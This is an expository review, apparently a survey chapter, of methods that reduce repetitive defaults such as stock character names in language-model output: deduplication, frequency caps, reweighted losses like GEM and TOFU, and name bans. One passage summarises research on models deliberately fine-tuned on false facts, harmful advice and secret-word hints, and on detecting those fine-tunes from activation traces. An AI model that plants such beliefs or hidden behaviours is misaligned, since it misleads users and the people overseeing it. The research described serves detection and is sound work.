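Jaccard similarity = runs in both documents / runs in either document

Comparing every pair this way would take too long. MinHash instead turns each run into a number and keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature. Similar documents tend to have similar signatures. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the chance of flagging a pair with similarity s is 1 − (1 − s^20)^450, which is 0.04% at s = 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. A second check then confirms that few edits would turn one document into the other.

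Paraphrases share few runs of words, so finding them takes semantic deduplication. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) does this for video by converting each item into a vector that represents its content, sorting the vectors into 10,000 groups, and keeping one item from each set of matches within a group. This removed about 30% of the training videos. For text, according to *CuraWeb* (2026), two documents usually count as duplicates if their similarity passes a fixed threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. *CuraWeb* replaces the threshold with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1, because a hard cut-off discards useful technical documents.

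Whether two texts are effectively duplicates also depends on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 web texts and compared how training on each text, and on altered or translated versions of it, would change a model's weights. In weak models the direction of the change depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable ones, a text and its translation pushed the weights in similar directions. Their theory estimates how many independent examples a dataset is worth:

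effective examples = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

Here n is the number of examples, K is the effective number of distinct meanings (the inverse of the collision probability), and ρ measures how similar the updates from two texts with the same meaning are. If 1,000 stories had only 50 distinct plots and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 91 independent stories. The researchers could test the effect on training only with exact copies, because the models they could afford to train were too small to recognise paraphrases. They also found that a fully synthetic corpus began to accumulate close matches at about a tenth of the size at which ordinary web text did.

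### What deduplication achieved in pretraining

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4, a collection of web text in which one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. This share was 1.926% with the original data, 0.189% with near-duplicates removed and 0.138% with shared passages removed. After a second pass through the data, the shares were 1.571%, 0.264% and 0.168%, so deduplication reduced copying at least tenfold after one pass but only six- to ninefold after two.

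Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the models' output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also found that one of the models Lee and colleagues had trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text than its counterpart.

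Even the repeated passages appeared less often in the output than in the training data, so their amplification factors were below 1. The thousandfold difference arose because the factors for passages with a single copy were close to zero. Stopping training early has a similar effect in the invented stories, where Elara's lead over the other names grows while her share of the output is still below her share of the training data.

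The figure is also weak evidence about single words. Ten copies would justify a tenfold difference, so the thousandfold difference is about 100 times too large. The passages were 100 characters long, or roughly 25 tokens, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token were 20% too likely, the passage would be 1.2^25, or about 95, times too likely. For a name one token long, the same error would turn a 6% share into about 7%.

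Deduplication is also incomplete. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies but not of those with more, probably because the programs missed some of the copies. They can miss altered copies, for example. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting ten versions of a passage in the training data, with a few tokens changed in each. A test for whether a model had trained on the passage was almost as accurate with four changed tokens as with none (0.87 against 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing).

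Repetition can harm a model's general performance too. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it filled a tenth of the training run (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). A model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did less damage. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern training budgets, again giving a tenth of the run to repeated documents (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026). At the worst number of repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the computing power. The loss itself rose little, by at most 4.2% across all the model sizes.

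All of these experiments measured memorization or loss. Lee and colleagues mention that repeated text could make a model's output less varied, which would be a default, but they did not test it.

### Repeated examples in fine-tuning

Synthetic fine-tuning data is especially prone to repetition, because a model that generates thousands of examples in separate sessions has no access to its earlier output. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a case in which a model generated 200 batches of questions, and 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. Deduplication would remove these near-duplicates.

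Fine-tuned models readily memorize repeated items. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) hid 1 to 50 copies each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary examples. They prompted four small models with the text that preceded each item. Llama 3.2 1B completed 16.4% of the items with 5 copies, 64.4% of those with 10 and 94.7% of those with 20. Gemma 3 1B completed only 7.7% at 20 copies and 61.7% at 50. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also found that, in datasets with many duplicates, the number of copies largely predicts which examples a model memorizes.

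In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, the text before each address was always followed by that same address, so extra copies affected only whether the model learned it. Sixty examples are more than enough for a model to learn the name Elara, but how often it uses the name depends on how many other names could appear in the same place.

Repetition can be useful. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the pretrained Olmo 3 7B on examples of step-by-step reasoning from Olmo 3's SFT data. They kept the number of training steps constant and varied how many different examples the model saw. A model that went through 400 examples 128 times beat one that saw 51,200 examples once by 12 to 26 percentage points on tests of mathematics and science. Part of the gain came from models finishing more of their answers,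 with completion rising from 24% after a single pass to 89% after 32 passes.

These are benchmark scores, and correct answers to a mathematics problem don't need to vary. The researchers also found that the model's predictions on held-out examples became more confident and less accurate as the number of repeats increased, which is a bad sign for open requests. Repeating every story equally would leave Elara's share at 6%, but choosing so few examples would change the mix of names. If one example in a hundred were a story, 400 examples would contain about four stories and at most four heroines' names. A model that simply copied them would have an effective choice of about four names instead of 77, by Skobelev and colleagues' formula for small samples.

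Semantic deduplication of fine-tuning data has had mixed results on benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied it to a pool of 90,000 examples. Compared with training on the whole pool, it lowered the average reasoning score from 17.91 to 12.83 for Llama 3.2 1B, from 38.83 to 33.11 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 45.36 to 43.74 for Qwen2.5 3B. Random subsets did about as well as the full pool, so the smaller amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Semantic deduplication did seem to help slightly as one step in a longer selection procedure. Leaving it out lowered the 1.5B model's average from 41.61 to 40.94 over three runs, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

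### Sixty different stories with the same heroine

None of the three methods would remove many of the 60 stories that use the name Elara, because their plots and wording differ. If two of them are each 800 tokens long and share 20 runs of five tokens, such as "a young woman named Elara", their Jaccard similarity is about 0.01, and the program has practically no chance of flagging them. Semantic deduplication might remove a few whose plots are close enough. It could remove more of the lighthouse stories, since a setting affects a story's meaning more than a name does, but the similarity between two stories about different events at a lighthouse would probably still be below a threshold of 0.95.

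Near-duplicate removal could even delete helpful variety. If someone copied a story about Elara and changed only her name, which appeared ten times, the two versions would have a similarity of about 0.88. The program would almost certainly flag the pair and remove one, although the second version used a different name.

A frequency cap addresses the imbalance directly by limiting how many examples may contain a given item, whether or not the examples are otherwise alike. A cap of ten stories per name removes 50 of the 60 Elara stories and leaves 950 stories in total. Elara's share falls to 10/950, or 1.05%, the same as every other name's. Developers who would rather keep all the stories could rename the heroine in those 50. OpenAI in effect set a cap of zero when it removed training data with creature words.

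The closest experimental support comes from Murray and colleagues, who removed the phrase "I hope it is correct" from some of Tülu 3's training examples, as a cap would. The model then used this default phrase less often.

A cap affects only what someone has chosen to count, so a cap on names does nothing about settings or plots. It also discards much of the data when the imbalance is severe. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of 11 core words in 88.3% of their generated stories. A cap of ten stories for each of those words would leave at most 227 of 1,000 such stories, 110 with a core word and 117 without. It then makes more sense to collect new stories, perhaps with requests that specify a subject.

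The right level for a cap isn't obvious either. Names in human fiction aren't equally common, so if the aim is to resemble human writing, the cap should follow the frequencies there rather than give 95 names equal shares. Elara is so rare in the WritingPrompts stories that a sample of 1,000 would usually include none about her.

### Varied requests or varied answers

Developers often try to make a dataset more varied by choosing requests on many subjects, but SFT trains the model on the answers, which can still be full of the same words. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a new answer to each of 117,000 requests, then selected datasets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples with more or less variety. They measured variety separately in the requests and in the answers, by the number of topics, the number of descriptive tags, and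 the number of different medium-frequency tokens.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset, and a judge model scored each resulting model's answers to test questions against those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. With 10,000 examples, going from the least to the most varied request topics raised the score by about 2 points out of 100. More varied tokens in the answers raised it by about 5 points, and by about 10 with 30,000 examples. More varied tokens in the requests lowered it.

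This is some evidence that the distribution of tokens in the answers deserves separate attention. Longer answers don't seem to explain the pattern, which held when the researchers kept answers to about 500 tokens. However, the judge was the same Llama model that had written the training answers. Selecting for different whole words instead of tokens also had no clear benefit, which is odd if the improvement comes from a richer vocabulary.

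Li and colleagues also measured judged quality, and didn't test for repetition by asking a model the same open question many times and counting the matches. Their selection method wouldn't target stock names very well. It ignores tokens that occur fewer than ten times, which they describe as mostly names, loanwords and typing errors, so it does nothing to include rare names. It also scores a dataset higher for containing many different tokens, regardless of how often each one appears. The invented stories, for example, contain 95 names whether Elara appears in 60 of them or in ten.

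### Mixing general text into a narrow dataset

Mixing has a clearer effect on another problem, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes a model's internal activity even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

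The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning had affected only the topic it covered, the average should have contained nothing recognisable.

They read the differences in two ways. One method translates a difference into the tokens it most resembles. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The other method adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activity while it writes. With that addition, a model trained on the false baking facts answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

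To check that these readings were informative, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With the readings and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general topic or purpose in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same thing, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that topic whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction in which the two differ. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models tested, better on web text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much overall that almost any replacement disrupted it.

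If this explanation is right, adding documents on other subjects should remove the benefit of a constant shift. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of general web text. Even 4,000 samples, a tenth of the number of false-fact documents, weakened the traces considerably. When the two amounts were equal, the GPT-5 investigator could no longer reliably identify the topic.

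Mixing in other data sometimes interfered with what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of added data removed the detectable traces but also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. Acceptance fell much less for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, though some relevant tokens never disappeared from Qwen's readings.

These traces are patterns in internal activity rather than defaults in the usual sense, and the 39% figure suggests that many are hard to notice in ordinary answers. Reducing a trace therefore doesn't necessarily reduce repeated answers. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training, so a constant shift probably doesn't explain the lighthouses in commercial chatbots' stories.

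### Which added text would dilute a name

General text helps in these experiments because it shows the model contexts where the narrow topic doesn't belong. That could keep a model from mentioning Elara in an answer about tax law, but only training on stories that were written for similar requests and use other names can make "Elara" less common in the model's stories.

The table compares several changes to the 1,000 stories, assuming the model fits the changed data perfectly. In the third and fourth rows, the added stories use the other 94 names equally often for their heroines. The last column applies the tenfold tilt from the discussion of reward training, at a temperature of 1.

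| Change to the data | Elara's share of the stories | Output at temperature 0.7 | Output after a tenfold tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or removal of duplicates | 6% | 12% | 39% |
| Any amount of unrelated text added | 6% | 12% | 39% |
| 1,000 stories with other names added | 3% | 5% | 24% |
| 4,700 stories with other names added | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Cap of ten stories per name | 1% | 1% | 10% |

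Adding 4,700 stories has the same effect on the name as removing 50. The cap takes far less work, but new stories can also add new settings and plots. Both changes remove the lead that a low temperature would enlarge. A later reward could still favour Elara, although there would be less of an existing preference to amplify.

The source of the added stories matters as much as their number, because more stories from the same model would leave Elara's share at 6%. Several source models are probably better than one, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on text from several sources predicted human writing better. But the stories of the two Olmo 3 lineages differ only slightly, so the benefit may be small. Many language models also share habits, such as including a lighthouse, which mixing their stories would not remove. Human stories would be the safer choice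 for diluting these shared habits.

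## Whether reweighting the training loss protects rare patterns

A cap works only on words that someone has thought to count. Developers can instead leave the dataset alone and weight some tokens or examples more heavily in the loss. Most of these methods set the weights by how well the model already predicts each token, so nobody has to list the overused words beforehand.

Klypa and Cherednichenko designed such a loss to correct two faults they see in SFT. The first is that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which in the invented stories would push each of the 94 less common names below 1%. The second is that the model forgets variety it learned in pretraining, such as the thousands of names that never appear in the stories. Plain cross-entropy does nothing to prevent this forgetting, because it is lowest when every name missing from the data has a probability of zero.

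### What each loss does to a common name

The simplest scheme divides each token's loss by its frequency:

loss = −(1 / number of occurrences) × log p

Here p is the model's probability for the actual token. If names are counted only among the heroines, Elara's 60 stories together weigh as much as the ten stories of any other name, so a fully fitted model gives all 95 names equally often. But the result depends on where the names are counted. If each of the other names also appears 500 times in mathematics problems elsewhere in the dataset, Elara is the rarest name in the dataset as a whole, and weights based on those counts would raise her share of the heroines to 35%.

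Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, needs no counts:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The strength γ controls how quickly a token stops mattering as the model becomes confident of it. The gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

At a strength of 2, focal loss gives a weight of about 0.03 to a token that the model predicts with 90% probability and about 1.20 to a token at 6%. This focuses training on tokens that the model doesn't yet predict well. But the weight peaks at a probability of around 10%, and a token at 1% gets only 1.07. An Elara story therefore counts slightly more than a story about one of the rarer heroines, and in a fully fitted model her share rises from 6% to 6.7%. Focal loss weakens strong habits much more. If a phrase ended 90% of the training answers and a single alternative ended the rest, the phrase's share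 would fall to about 69%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, introduced a loss called GEM, which adds a second term to cross-entropy:

loss = −log p + sum over the vocabulary of (tempered probability × log probability)

The tempered probability is the one a token would have at a temperature β below 1, and training treats it as a constant. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that the gradient is the same as for cross-entropy on the tempered probabilities. The average push on a token's score becomes

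push = data rate − model's probability at temperature β

Training therefore stops changing the model once its output, sampled at temperature β, would match the data. At a temperature of 1, the model's output distribution is flatter than the data's. With β at 0.8, Elara's share settles at 4.3%.

GEM also slows forgetting, because lowering the temperature shrinks small probabilities the most. If a name is missing from the stories and has 1/100 of the leading name's probability, then at β = 0.8 the loss pushes it down as if its probability were only about 1/316 of the leading name's. The missing name's probability still goes to zero if training continues long enough, because the name never appears in the data.

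TOFU, the loss that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, combines the two ideas:

loss = −g × β × log(tempered probability of the actual token)

It computes the focal weight g from the model's ordinary probability and treats g as a constant. The table applies each loss to the invented stories, assuming a full fit. It uses the strengths that Klypa and Cherednichenko chose for focal loss and TOFU, and the last column adds the tenfold tilt from reward training at a temperature of 1.

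| Loss | Elara's share at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.7 | After a tenfold tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6% | 12% | 39% |
| Inverse frequency, counted over heroines | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 7% | 15% | 43% |
| GEM, β = 0.8 | 4% | 8% | 31% |
| TOFU, γ = 3 and β = 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 33% |

By this calculation, the focal part of TOFU slightly hurts the rare names, and all of the improvement comes from the temperature. But real fine-tuning usually stops well before a full fit, so the losses also need to be tested on real models.

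### Testing the losses on nine models

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Olmo 2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 synthetic instructions and answers, and repeated the experiment with 57,400 highly rated answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also fine-tuned three math models on 100,000 worked solutions.

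The general models wrote ten endings for each of 100 very short stories and ten answers to each of 129 short requests, all at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured variety with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as responses to the same prompt share more words and phrases. A Llama model rated quality from 0 to 5. A third test, NoveltyBench, counted how many of ten answers were meaningfully different. The table averages the six models' results after training on Alpaca.

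| Training | Story overlap | Story quality | Request overlap | Request quality | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 | not reported |
| Plain SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

TOFU roughly halved the overlap that plain SFT produced, and quality fell by about 0.2 points. Of the four training losses in the table, TOFU also produced the least overlap with UltraFeedback and, for the three models tested, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Another loss, λ-PR, reduced the story overlap to 4.1 but lowered quality to 2.8, below that of the original models.

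One example illustrates the scores. When asked ten times for a funny joke, the Mistral model trained with plain SFT told the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms three times and the one about why the chicken went to the séance four times. The TOFU version repeated itself much less, but some of its jokes made no sense, including one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

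In all nine combinations of model and mathematics test, TOFU had a higher chance than plain SFT of getting at least one of 16 attempts right, but its average success rate was lower in eight. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school arithmetic, for example, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the researchers sampled plain SFT at temperature 1 but GEM and TOFU at 0.3, after finding that results for GEM and TOFU varied too much at 1.

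Factual knowledge hardly changed. On ARC, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 69.7% with plain SFT and 69.8% with TOFU. On the broader MMLU test, it was 57.1% with plain SFT and 56.8% with TOFU. Both tests used greedy decoding, so they didn't measure errors that come from sampling less likely answers.

The paper concludes that TOFU does not weaken safety. Among the models with working safeguards, the share of malicious requests answered on one test rose from 54.4% to 56.8% for Qwen3 and from 49.3% to 52.4% for Phi-4. On a second test, the share fell for Qwen3 and rose for Phi-4. These differences are too small to show much. By comparison, GEM raised the share on the first test by more than 7 points for both models. The other four models complied with most malicious requests regardless of which loss was used.

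### Variety or a higher temperature

The results show that a different loss can make answers more varied, but they are weaker evidence that neglect and forgetting caused the narrowing. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that both did, because focal loss targets neglect, GEM targets forgetting, and each increased variety by itself. However, almost any method that flattens a model's probabilities would reduce overlap between answers. To test for neglect, the researchers would have to count how often items that are rare in Alpaca appear in the answers. To test for forgetting, they would have to count how often the answers include options that the original model produced but Alpaca lacks.

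They also didn't compare the variety of the answers with that of the training data. Skobelev and colleagues found that plain SFT can raise or lower a model's variety toward its target's. If Alpaca's answers are repetitive, plain SFT could be reducing variety by copying them accurately, in which case TOFU would be making the model more varied than its data.

An obvious control for GEM is a model trained with plain cross-entropy and sampled at a higher temperature. A model fully fitted with GEM at β = 0.8 gives the same distribution as one fully fitted with cross-entropy and sampled at a temperature of 1.25 (1/0.8). Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge this and argue that GEM reaches a different solution in practice because fine-tuning is short. That is reasonable, but they sampled every model at a temperature of 1 in the story and request tests, so those tests don't show how much of the gain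 a user could get by raising the temperature alone.

Li and colleagues also found that GEM made output more varied and reduced forgetting. The extra variety helps most when a system samples many answers and keeps the best one. They report the gains over cross-entropy as 5 points for chat and 8 for code in the introduction, but as 3.1 and 7 in the results section.

### Adding variety only where there is a choice

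A flatter distribution does harm where only one token is correct, as in the middle of a calculation. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a bonus for uncertainty on every token lowered average accuracy from 51.3% to 50.4%. Limiting the bonus to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain raised accuracy to 52.3%.

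Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, use a similar restriction. Their loss is

loss = −log p + M × (p − 0.5)²

M is 1 where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a relatively low combined probability, and 0 elsewhere. The added term is smallest when the actual token has a probability of 50%, so it discourages near-certainty. On competition mathematics, a small Llama model trained this way had a Self-BLEU score of 35.6, compared with 38.5 for GEM and 43.1 for cross-entropy. A method called DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts well, raised the score to 51.3.

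The term reduces the dominance of one option only when that option has more than half the probability, so it would not help with stock names. Every name in the invented stories has a probability far below 50%, so the term pushes all of them up, and pushes Elara up slightly more than the rest. A fully fitted model would use the name Elara in a little over 6% of its stories.

Two other methods from 2026 change the training examples or their weights without treating tokens individually. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weights each example partly by how much its internal representation in the model differs from those of the other examples. "Diversity" in the paper refers to the training data, and the main results concern accuracy and forgetting, so they don't show whether the trained models give more varied answers. Two stories that differ only in the heroine's name would also have nearly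 identical representations under this method.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) keep the ordinary loss and build a more varied training set. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write five programs for each problem, showing it its earlier attempts and asking for a different solution. They then trained the model on all five programs, whether or not they worked, with only the problem as the prompt.

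They measured variety by comparing the structure of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, variety rose from 0.072 to 0.264. Training on five independent attempts instead lowered it to 0.043. The chance of at least one correct program in 100 attempts rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while the success rate of a single attempt fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. No sampling temperature between 0.6 and 3 gave the original model as much structural variety.

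This is better evidence than the Self-BLEU scores, because the researchers compared only working programs and also tried raising the temperature. The method could also weaken a very strong default in fiction. If a model named every software developer Marcus Chen but followed an instruction to use a new name each time, the name would appear in only one of every five training stories. The method would do little about a name used 6% of the time, such as Elara, because drawing five different names in a row from the invented distribution lowers her share only to about 5.4%.

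### Confidence does not reveal an overused word

Focal loss, GEM, TOFU and SED-SFT all use the model's own probabilities, which show how common the model predicts a token will be in a given context, not whether the token is more common there than it should be. A model that names every software developer Marcus Chen gives "Chen" a very high probability after "Marcus", and it may give "York" an equally high probability after "New" in a story set in Manhattan. If both probabilities are 90%, focal loss gives both tokens a weight of 0.03.

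The same problem occurs at lower probabilities. If a dataset names 6% of its heroines Elara and another 6% Mary, the losses treat the two names identically, even if Mary is that common in human fiction and Elara almost never appears there. A weight that corrected the imbalance would need an outside reference:

weight = rate in human fiction / rate in the fine-tuning data

If Elara's rate in human fiction were 0.1%, stories using the name would get a weight of 1/60. If every other name were weighted the same way, a fully fitted model would reproduce the human frequencies for the names in the dataset. Someone would have to choose the items and count them in comparable human stories, which confidence-based weights were supposed to avoid. This weighting also has much the same effect as a cap.

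GEM indirectly uses an outside reference to some extent. Elara is rare in pretraining text, so a method that slows the loss of pretrained names helps keep ordinary alternatives available. That may be the best argument for using these losses to reduce stock names, but none of the experiments included a count of names.

### What later preference training could undo

Nobody appears to have shown that the extra variety survives preference training. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave the effect on later RL open, and Li and colleagues leave RL and preference training to future work. Chen and colleagues continued with RL but measured only accuracy afterwards. Their method scored 2.06 points higher than cross-entropy for the Llama model and 1.20 points higher for a Qwen model. More variety after SFT doesn't guarantee a better starting point for RL, since GEM scored below cross-entropy for both models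 after RL, although it had produced more varied text than cross-entropy before RL in the Llama test.

Indirect evidence suggests that variety preserved during SFT may not survive preference training. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, which compared two versions of Olmo 3, the version that was more varied after SFT lost more variety during DPO, and both finished at about the same level. RL itself may reduce variety less. Models that went from pretraining to RL without SFT or DPO kept 93% of the original variety on average, but their stories were judged no better than the pretrained model's.

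*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to expect models to lose rare patterns during preference training. It proves that RL from human feedback and DPO strongly over-represent the majority preference when people disagree. Suppose two words are equally likely before this training, and 60% of judges prefer one of them. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the upper end of the range the paper describes as typical, the optimal model produces that word 98% of the time.

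A flatter starting distribution offers little protection against a tilt that large. In the invented stories, a hundredfold tilt towards the name Elara would raise its share to 86% after plain SFT and 82% after GEM.

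## Whether a default can be suppressed after training

Later training can undo the variety that SFT preserved, so some methods act on the finished model instead. The simplest is to tell the model which words to avoid. Others change how the software picks words, or retrain the model to avoid a list of overused phrases. All can make a particular word rarer, but another word may take its place.

### Telling the model what to avoid

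Developers already use such bans. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they come off as disingenuous. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned the same three words, but the one for Opus 4.7 did not. Willison presumes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that the newer model no longer overused them. Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) calls the ban's return a "hot fix" for a habit that was hard to train out or that someone reported too late. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins is a similar stopgap. Neither company appears to have published figures on how well its ban works.

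How often a ban fails depends on how likely the word was originally. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 2,500 prompts with one expected answer each, such as the capital of France, and forbade that answer. Words with an original probability below 20% still appeared in 5% of the samples, and words with a probability of at least 80% appeared in 44%. The ban made the most likely words much rarer, but it had almost no effect on the unlikely words on average, because some became less likely and others more likely. This is a harsh test because "Paris" is the right answer to its prompt, whereas a heroine could have thousands of other names.

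An instruction not to use a word also has to include that word, which may make the model more likely to use it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found signs of this effect in most of the nine open models they tested, but hardly any in GPT-OSS-20B. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from that of merely mentioning it.

### Banning a model's twenty favorite names

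In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde compared eight ways of prompting for stories, including a plain request. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. The stories usually had to include five items, given in the prompt as words or pictures. Another model extracted 88,919 characters, 57,878 of whom had proper names.

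The main measure is collision probability, the share of all pairs of named characters that have the same name, computed over the stories that one model wrote with one strategy. The researchers split it into a part from "known" names, which each made up at least 2% of the model's characters before any intervention, and a part from "emergent" names, which are all the others. A method that only replaces one default with another lowers the known part and raises the emergent part.

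Without intervention, the collision probability averaged 7.3%, the same as if each model chose among about 14 equally likely names. The table gives averages across models. A name counts as real if it appears in a US register of given names.

| Strategy | Share of the most common name | Collision probability from emergent names | Real names in English stories | Tokens per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
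| No intervention | 20.9% | 0.2% | 52% | 1× |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 0.5% | 46% | not reported |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | 7.9% | 1.4% | 20% | 1.3× |
| Story with placeholders, then names | 10.2% | 1.1% | 39% | 3.0× |
| Reviewer that tracks names and requests changes | 5.0% | 0.8% | 38% | 2.8× |
| Several drafts of names, moderate penalty | 3.4% | 0.4% | 44% | 3.3× |
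| Several drafts of names, strict rule | 2.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 3.3× |

A general request to avoid clichés didn't help. The explicit ban reduced the known part, the listed names, from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the emergent part was larger than under any other strategy. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber, and after the ban it named 44 Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. The share of real names fell by more than half in English, Spanish and German, and from 76% to 41% in French.

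The new names are less concentrated than the old ones in the averages Mozo Quesada and colleagues report, although they write that the new names concentrate just as heavily. The total collision probability fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, equivalent to going from 14 equally common names to about 60, and it fell in 19 of the 20 models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which had used proper names in only 12% of its stories. The ban seems to have prompted it to name more characters, including 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine.

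### Why a peak remains

How much a ban helps depends on the probabilities of the names that remain. In the invented dataset, banning Elara leaves 94 equally likely names, so no new default appears. Suppose instead that every name is half as likely as the one before it:

50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on

If the software removes the most common name and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%, they are again 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Even after 20 such removals, the most common remaining name has a probability of 50%, and the collision probability is still 33%.

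Real models fall between these extremes. Their five most common names covered 45.5% of the characters on average, so the 20 banned names could plausibly have covered 60%. If the remaining names grew proportionally to make up that 60%, each would become 2.5 times as common. Collisions among them would then be 2.5², or 6.25, times as frequent, rising from 0.2% to about 1.3%. The measured rate was 1.4%, so rescaling could explain most of the displacement.

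But it doesn't explain every new favorite. Before the ban, Veyra was not among Ministral 3 14B's 20 most common names. After the ban, the model gave that name to 42 characters, compared with the 30 it had previously called Elias. The ban seems to have pushed the model towards invented names, where it has other favorites. A longer list would catch Veyra, but another name could then replace it.

### Drafting names and tracking their use

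The most effective strategy chooses the names separately from the story. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters. A second request asks for five sets of names and a probability for each, which applies verbalized sampling to names alone. A program then gives every name a score, which is its share of the characters in the model's unmodified stories or its share in the current run, whichever is larger. It picks one of the five sets at random, with weights proportional to

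stated probability × e^(−λ × sum of the scores in the set)

The moderate version used a penalty strength λ of 10, at which a name with a 20% share reduces its set's weight to about a seventh. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%, or the set with the lowest total score if none exists. The program then fills in the names and updates its counts, so a new favorite soon becomes less likely too.

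The strict version reduced the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%, a drop of 95%. Most of this came from drafting, since the probability fell to 0.8%, a drop of 89%, even with λ at zero, where the counts had no influence. Placeholders with a single set of names reduced it by only about 60%, so asking for several sets also matters.

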